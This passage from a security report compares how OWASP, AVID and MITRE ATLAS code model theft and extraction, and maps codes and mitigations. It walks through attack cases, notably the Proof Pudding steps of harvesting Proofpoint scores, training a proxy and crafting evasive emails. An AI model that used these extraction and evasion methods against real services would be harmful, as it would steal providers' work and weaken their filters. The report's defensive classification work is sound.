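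These measures work better against denial of wallet than against extraction. The attack on ada cost $4, so a spending cap would hardly have affected it, but a simple count of requests would have exposed it. Caps would do more against a distillation campaign run from one account, but a campaign run from 24,000 accounts would have a separate cap for each account.

Published summaries of the new edition don't indicate that another category covers weight theft. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* says Supply Chain covers malicious or compromised components that enter an application, such as model files that run an attacker's code. It says Sensitive Information Disclosure covers leaks of memorised training data and of documents that a model retrieves. Infosecurity Magazine's definition of Sensitive Information Disclosure includes "proprietary data", which could cover weights that the application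 itself exposes, but hardly weights that an employee steals.

### The old label in current guidance

Some organisations still use the 2023 label for weight theft. All six controls in the model weights table of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* cite "LLM10: Model Theft". None of them limits inference, so replacing the old label with Unbounded Consumption would make the table harder to understand.

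0DIN's references have the same gap. For the disclosure of weights, 0DIN cites only OWASP's 2023 code for Model Theft. It gives both a 2023 and a 2025 code for content manipulation, so it has updated at least some of its entries. Its entry on Unbounded Consumption also has both, but the 2023 code is for Model Denial of Service, not Model Theft. 0DIN's example of weight disclosure is a researcher who exploits the infrastructure that runs a model and retrieves the weights. OWASP removed this kind of break-in from its examples in 2025.

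The number LLM10 has become ambiguous without an edition year. It meant Model Theft in 2023 and Unbounded Consumption in 2025, and in the 2026 edition it means Improper Output Handling, the failure to check a model's output before other software uses it. A policy that requires "controls for LLM10" could refer to any of these three risks, only one of which is mainly about theft.

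## How AVID and MITRE ATLAS code model theft

AVID tags what went wrong in a model theft, while ATLAS lists the steps the attacker took. Analysts have used both catalogues to code stolen files and copying through queries. In ATLAS, the code for copying through queries depends on why the attacker wants the copy.

### How AVID tags a record

Each category code in AVID's effect view starts with a letter for its domain: S for security, E for ethics or P for performance. Category codes end in two zeros, and their subcategories count up from there, so S0601, ingest poisoning, comes under S0600, data poisoning. The lifecycle view has six stages, coded L01 to L06, which AVID took from CRISP-DM, a widely used process for data-mining projects. The stages are business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment.

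AVID's *Schema* sets out the tag format, which AVID adapted from MISP, a system for labelling and sharing information about security threats. Each tag consists of the taxonomy, then a broad heading, then a narrower one. The tag for model theft is `avid-effect:security:S0502`.

AVID's worked example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting abuse in 2016. The record has four categories: ingest poisoning (S0601), group fairness (E0101), toxicity (E0301) and deployment (L06). MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) also has four codes for the incident, but they form a sequence: the users reached Tay through Twitter, exploited its ability to learn from conversations, poisoned its data and so degraded its behaviour. Only AVID's tags show that the harm involved toxicity and fairness, but they don't show the order of events.

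AVID has two kinds of record, reports and vulnerabilities. According to AVID's *Database*, a report describes one concrete occurrence and its evidence, and a vulnerability describes a recurring failure. AVID's *Base Classes* adds that a vulnerability can concern a dataset, a model, a whole system, or more than one of these.

AVID reports come in four types, ordered by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An issue is based on one or a few samples, an advisory on several incidents, a measurement on data and a metric, and a detection on a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test. The order doesn't reflect severity. The leak of a company's entire model would probably be an issue, the lowest type, while an experiment that copied a small part of a model and measured the match would be a measurement.

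### What S0502 covers

AVID lists model theft (S0502) as a subcategory of exfiltration (S0500). It is unclear from the names alone whether S0502 covers only copying a model through queries. "Exfiltration" suggests files leaving a network, and "model theft" could mean taking a model by any route.

0DIN's published mapping assigns both S0500 and S0502 to the disclosure of a model's weights and layers, and its example is a break-in. The description also includes attackers who deduce a model's internals, which would cover extracting a final layer through an API. A team that used S0502 only for theft through queries would therefore produce records that don't match 0DIN's.

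The lifecycle tag doesn't remove the ambiguity about how a model was stolen. A customer's copying of a deployed model through queries and an intruder's theft of its weights from the server would both get L06, deployment, so an analyst who uses S0502 should describe the route in the text of the record.

0DIN's mappings also separate theft from overload. For Unbounded Consumption, 0DIN lists S0302 (excessive queries) and a performance code, P0600 (scaling). It lists neither S0500 nor S0502, although OWASP's category of the same name includes model extraction. A team that used this mapping to convert its LLM10:2025 findings into AVID tags would record a cloned model as a case of excessive queries.

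### AVID's narrower scope and wider choice of taxonomies

AVID originally covered all kinds of machine learning. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced that the database would now cover general-purpose AI: generative models, the systems and agents built on them, and the tools for building them. The release added 277 reports. AVID kept its older records but marked those from before 2025 as legacy entries.

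AVID has also paused adding vulnerabilities because, according to Majumdar, the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. A new extraction method would therefore enter the database as a report, even if it worked against many models.

The other major change is that AVID no longer maps every record to its own taxonomy, which is now one of several in a library. Users can also classify the same evidence by ATLAS technique, by CVSS score (a standard measure of a software flaw's severity) or by a scheme of their own. Majumdar argues that no single taxonomy captures everything that can go wrong with AI. The ambiguity of S0502 is now less serious, because an ATLAS code on the same record can show how the model was stolen.

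None of the first 175 reports numbered for 2026 has model theft or extraction in its title. They mostly concern software flaws, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the results of automated scans. Several of the software flaws let an attacker read or write files on a server, so some could expose model files.

### Two routes to the same impact in ATLAS

In ATLAS version 2026.07, an analyst can describe either main route of model theft with three codes. A thief who copies a model through queries first gets access to its API (AML.T0040), then collects the model's answers and trains a copy on them (Extract AI Model, AML.T0024.002). The result is AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004), which MITRE describes as unlimited use of a service without paying the owner.

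A thief who breaks into the network finds and gathers the model's files (AML.T0035, AI Artifact Collection), then moves them out (AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means). The impact code is the same. A full record would also include how the thief got in, for example with a stolen password.

The table gives MITRE's tactic, maturity rating and linked mitigations for these techniques and for three related ones. Mitigation codes omit the prefix "AML."

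| Technique | Tactic | Maturity | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | AI Model Access | Realized | M0019 access control in production; M0024 telemetry logging |
| Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Exfiltration | Realized | M0002 output obfuscation for predictive AI; M0004 query limits; M0024 telemetry logging; M0035 AI red team |
| AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | Collection | Realized | M0001 limits on releasing model artifacts; M0005 access control at rest; M0012 encryption; M0017 distribution methods |
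| Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Exfiltration | Realized | M0005 access control at rest |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004) | Impact | Realized | M0005 access control at rest; M0012 encryption; M0017 distribution methods |
| Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | AI Model Access | Demonstrated | M0005 access control at rest; M0017 distribution methods |
| Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | M0000 limits on public information; M0001 limits on releasing model artifacts; M0002 output obfuscation for predictive AI; M0004 query limits; M0019 access control in production |
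| Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | M0002 output obfuscation for predictive AI; M0004 query limits; M0024 telemetry logging |

"Realized" is the highest maturity rating. According to insidejob's *Extract AI Model*, a third-party page, it applies to techniques observed in real-world attacks. "Demonstrated", one level lower, applies to techniques shown to work in exercises on realistic systems.

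The ratings apply to techniques, not specifically to model theft. In December 2022, for example, attackers planted a malicious package among the software that PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit, depends on. The package sent them usernames, system settings and files from users' home folders. MITRE codes this as Exfiltration via Cyber Means, although the files it lists don't include a model. The technique's "Realized" rating is therefore not evidence that anyone has stolen model weights this way.

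The real-world evidence for extraction is more direct. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS material, presents the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 as a seven-step incident on its page *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude*. It also lists the case under AI Intellectual Property Theft. The page's summary attributes the campaigns to the three companies without calling this an allegation, so a reader who sees only the ATLAS entry could miss that the account comes from a competitor.

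On March 30, 2026, MITRE also added a code for the resellers behind those campaigns, AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005). The entry cites Anthropic's statement from five weeks earlier. The code covers commercial services that spread an attacker's traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms. These services are unrelated to proxy models, which are copies of a target.

### Names that changed from "ML" to "AI"

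MITRE has replaced "ML" with "AI" in the names of its techniques but kept the codes. 0DIN still uses the older names, such as "Full ML Model Access" for AML.T0044 and "Denial of ML Service" for AML.T0029. OWASP's 2023 entry on model theft links to the ML Model Access tactic, which is now AI Model Access (AML.TA0000). CIRCL's *mitre atlas attack pattern* contains an older copy of the ATLAS text, which has "machine learning" in descriptions where the current version has "AI".

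The codes still start with AML, for adversarial machine learning, so searching by code is more reliable than searching by name, especially in documents written before the change.

### What the linked mitigations leave out

The three mitigations for AI Intellectual Property Theft protect the model's files by restricting access to stored models, encrypting them, and keeping them off customers' devices. None would stop a customer from training a copy on the model's answers, although the entry lists extraction as a way to steal a model. A team that read only the entry for this impact would miss the query limits and logging that MITRE links to Extract AI Model.

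MITRE recommends obfuscating a model's outputs by giving less precise scores, showing fewer results, or withholding details such as logits. But the mitigation's name and description limit it to predictive AI, such as classifiers, while the Extract AI Model technique also applies to generative AI and agents. A language model's owner who took this literally would have only query limits, logging and red teaming. This scope is too narrow, because hiding logits can also protect a language model's final layer.

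MITRE's advice on query limits is more detailed than OWASP's 2025 advice to limit requests from a single source. MITRE recommends short-term and long-term limits for each user, API key, organisation and device. It also advises providers to look for attackers who spread their requests over many accounts or keep changing accounts, as the resellers of Claude allegedly did. MITRE acknowledges that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests.

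MITRE and OWASP group these threats differently, as a newer mitigation shows. On July 31, 2026, MITRE added Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036), which covers caps on computing time, output length and spending, and cited OWASP's entry on Unbounded Consumption. MITRE links the mitigation to Denial of AI Service and to Cost Harvesting, the deliberate inflation of a victim's bills, but not to Extract AI Model. Leaving out extraction is sensible because such caps do little against it.

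D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, has even less on extraction. Its *Extract AI Model* page repeats the ATLAS definition but lists no artifacts, which are the files, traffic and other digital objects that D3FEND uses to connect attacks to countermeasures.

### When the copy prepares another attack

An attacker may want a model mainly to practice attacks on it. Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) covers an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters and can then test attacks offline, where the owner can't see them. Attackers can get this access without a break-in. In one ATLAS case study, researchers got full access to models in compiled form by downloading Android apps from Google's store and unpacking the models inside them.

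Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) covers models that stand in for the target model. An attacker can train one on similar data, replicate the target through queries, or use an existing model. The code for the first method, AML.T0005.000, also fits ML05's scenario, in which a competitor retrains a model from stolen data.

Replication through queries, AML.T0005.001, overlaps almost completely with Extract AI Model, and MITRE describes the training in the same words for both. MITRE puts Extract AI Model under the Exfiltration tactic because the attacker takes something valuable, and replication under AI Attack Staging because the attacker is preparing a later attack. A provider who sees only the queries can't tell which code applies.

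MITRE's own case studies don't follow the distinction consistently. In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley copied commercial translation services, including Google Translate, by training a model on their translations. The copy was nearly as good as the originals, and the researchers also used it to find inputs that made the real services mistranslate. MITRE codes the case as replication followed by AI Intellectual Property Theft and leaves out Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002), so a search of the case studies for that technique would miss this clear example of extraction.

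MITRE's record of a Microsoft exercise in the same year has the opposite gap. The company's red team entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and training data of an internal Azure service, and took both. It then used them to craft inputs that evaded the live model. MITRE records the collection and exfiltration but not intellectual property theft, although the team took the actual file, possibly because the team worked for the owner and wanted to disrupt the service, not to use the model for free. But the Berkeley case was an exercise too, so the impact code seems to depend on what the analyst chose to emphasise.

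### Proof Pudding in each scheme

Proof Pudding is a project in which researchers at Silent Break Security, a security firm, copied the spam filter of the email security company Proofpoint and used the copy to get past the original. It has an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2019-20634, an AVID record, AVID-2023-V009, and an ATLAS case study, AML.CS0008. MITRE dates it to September 2019 and classes it as an exercise. The case study has five steps:

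1. The researchers discovered that Proofpoint's system left the model's scores in email headers, the technical information that accompanies a message (AML.T0063, Discover AI Model Outputs).
2. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores (AML.T0047, AI-Enabled Product or Service).
3. They trained a copy on the emails and scores (AML.T0005.001, Train Proxy via Replication).
4. They searched the copy for words that raised or lowered the score (AML.T0043.002, Black-Box Transfer).
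5. They wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored as safe (AML.T0015, Evade AI Model).

The researchers used correlations to choose one of the several scores in the headers, "mlxlogscore", that reflected the overall safety of an email. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails. The copy was a neural network that used a "bag of words", so it considered which words an email contained but not their order. Words such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly.

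The second step has the code for a product that contains AI rather than for an inference API. The researchers could copy Proofpoint's model without direct access to it, because ordinary email carried both the inputs and the outputs.

MITRE did not code an exfiltration step or intellectual property theft in this case. The technique Extract AI Model would also fit, since MITRE defines it as covering ways to obtain "a functional copy of a private model" and the case study describes the researchers' model as a functional copy. MITRE evidently treated the copy as a means of evading the filter. However, the Berkeley researchers also used their copy to attack the original, and MITRE coded that case as theft.

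The ATLAS row in the table below is MITRE's published coding. The other rows are interpretations based on the facts of the case. The AVID row relies on AVID's category names and does not reproduce the tags in AVID's record.

| Scheme | Coding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | T0063, T0047, T0005.001, T0043.002, T0015 | Published by MITRE |
| AVID | S0301 information leak; S0502 model theft; S0400 model bypass; L06 deployment | Argument |
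| ML05:2023 | Right kind of system, but outside the definition | Argument |
| LLM10:2023 | Matches the shadow-model example, but wrong kind of system | Argument |
| LLM10:2025 | Matches "Model Extraction via API", but wrong kind of system | Argument |

Under AVID, the exposed scores are an information leak, the copy is model theft if S0502 includes copying through queries, and the successful emails are a model bypass. The stage is deployment because the filter was in use at the time. The record is a legacy entry because it dates from before 2025.

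The Proofpoint case falls into a gap between the two OWASP lists. Proofpoint's filter is an ordinary machine learning system, so it falls under the list that contains ML05. But ML05 requires access to the model's parameters, and the researchers obtained only scores, which they used to build a copy with its own parameters. ML01, Input Manipulation Attack, covers the emails that got past the filter but not the copying that made them possible.

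The LLM list has the opposite problem, because the method matches its 2023 example of a shadow model and the 2025 counterpart, but the filter was not an application built on a large language model. The 2025 name is also misleading here. The researchers sent many emails, but the main weakness was the precise score Proofpoint revealed for each one, not the number it processed.

The schemes also differ in whether they point to the obvious fix of removing the scores from the headers. MITRE links output obfuscation to both discovering the scores and training the copy. OWASP's 2025 advice to limit logits and logprobs applies the same idea to language models. None of ML05's seven controls involves hiding a model's outputs, so a team that relied on that entry could have encrypted the filter, restricted access to it and watermarked it, and still sent out the scores with every email.
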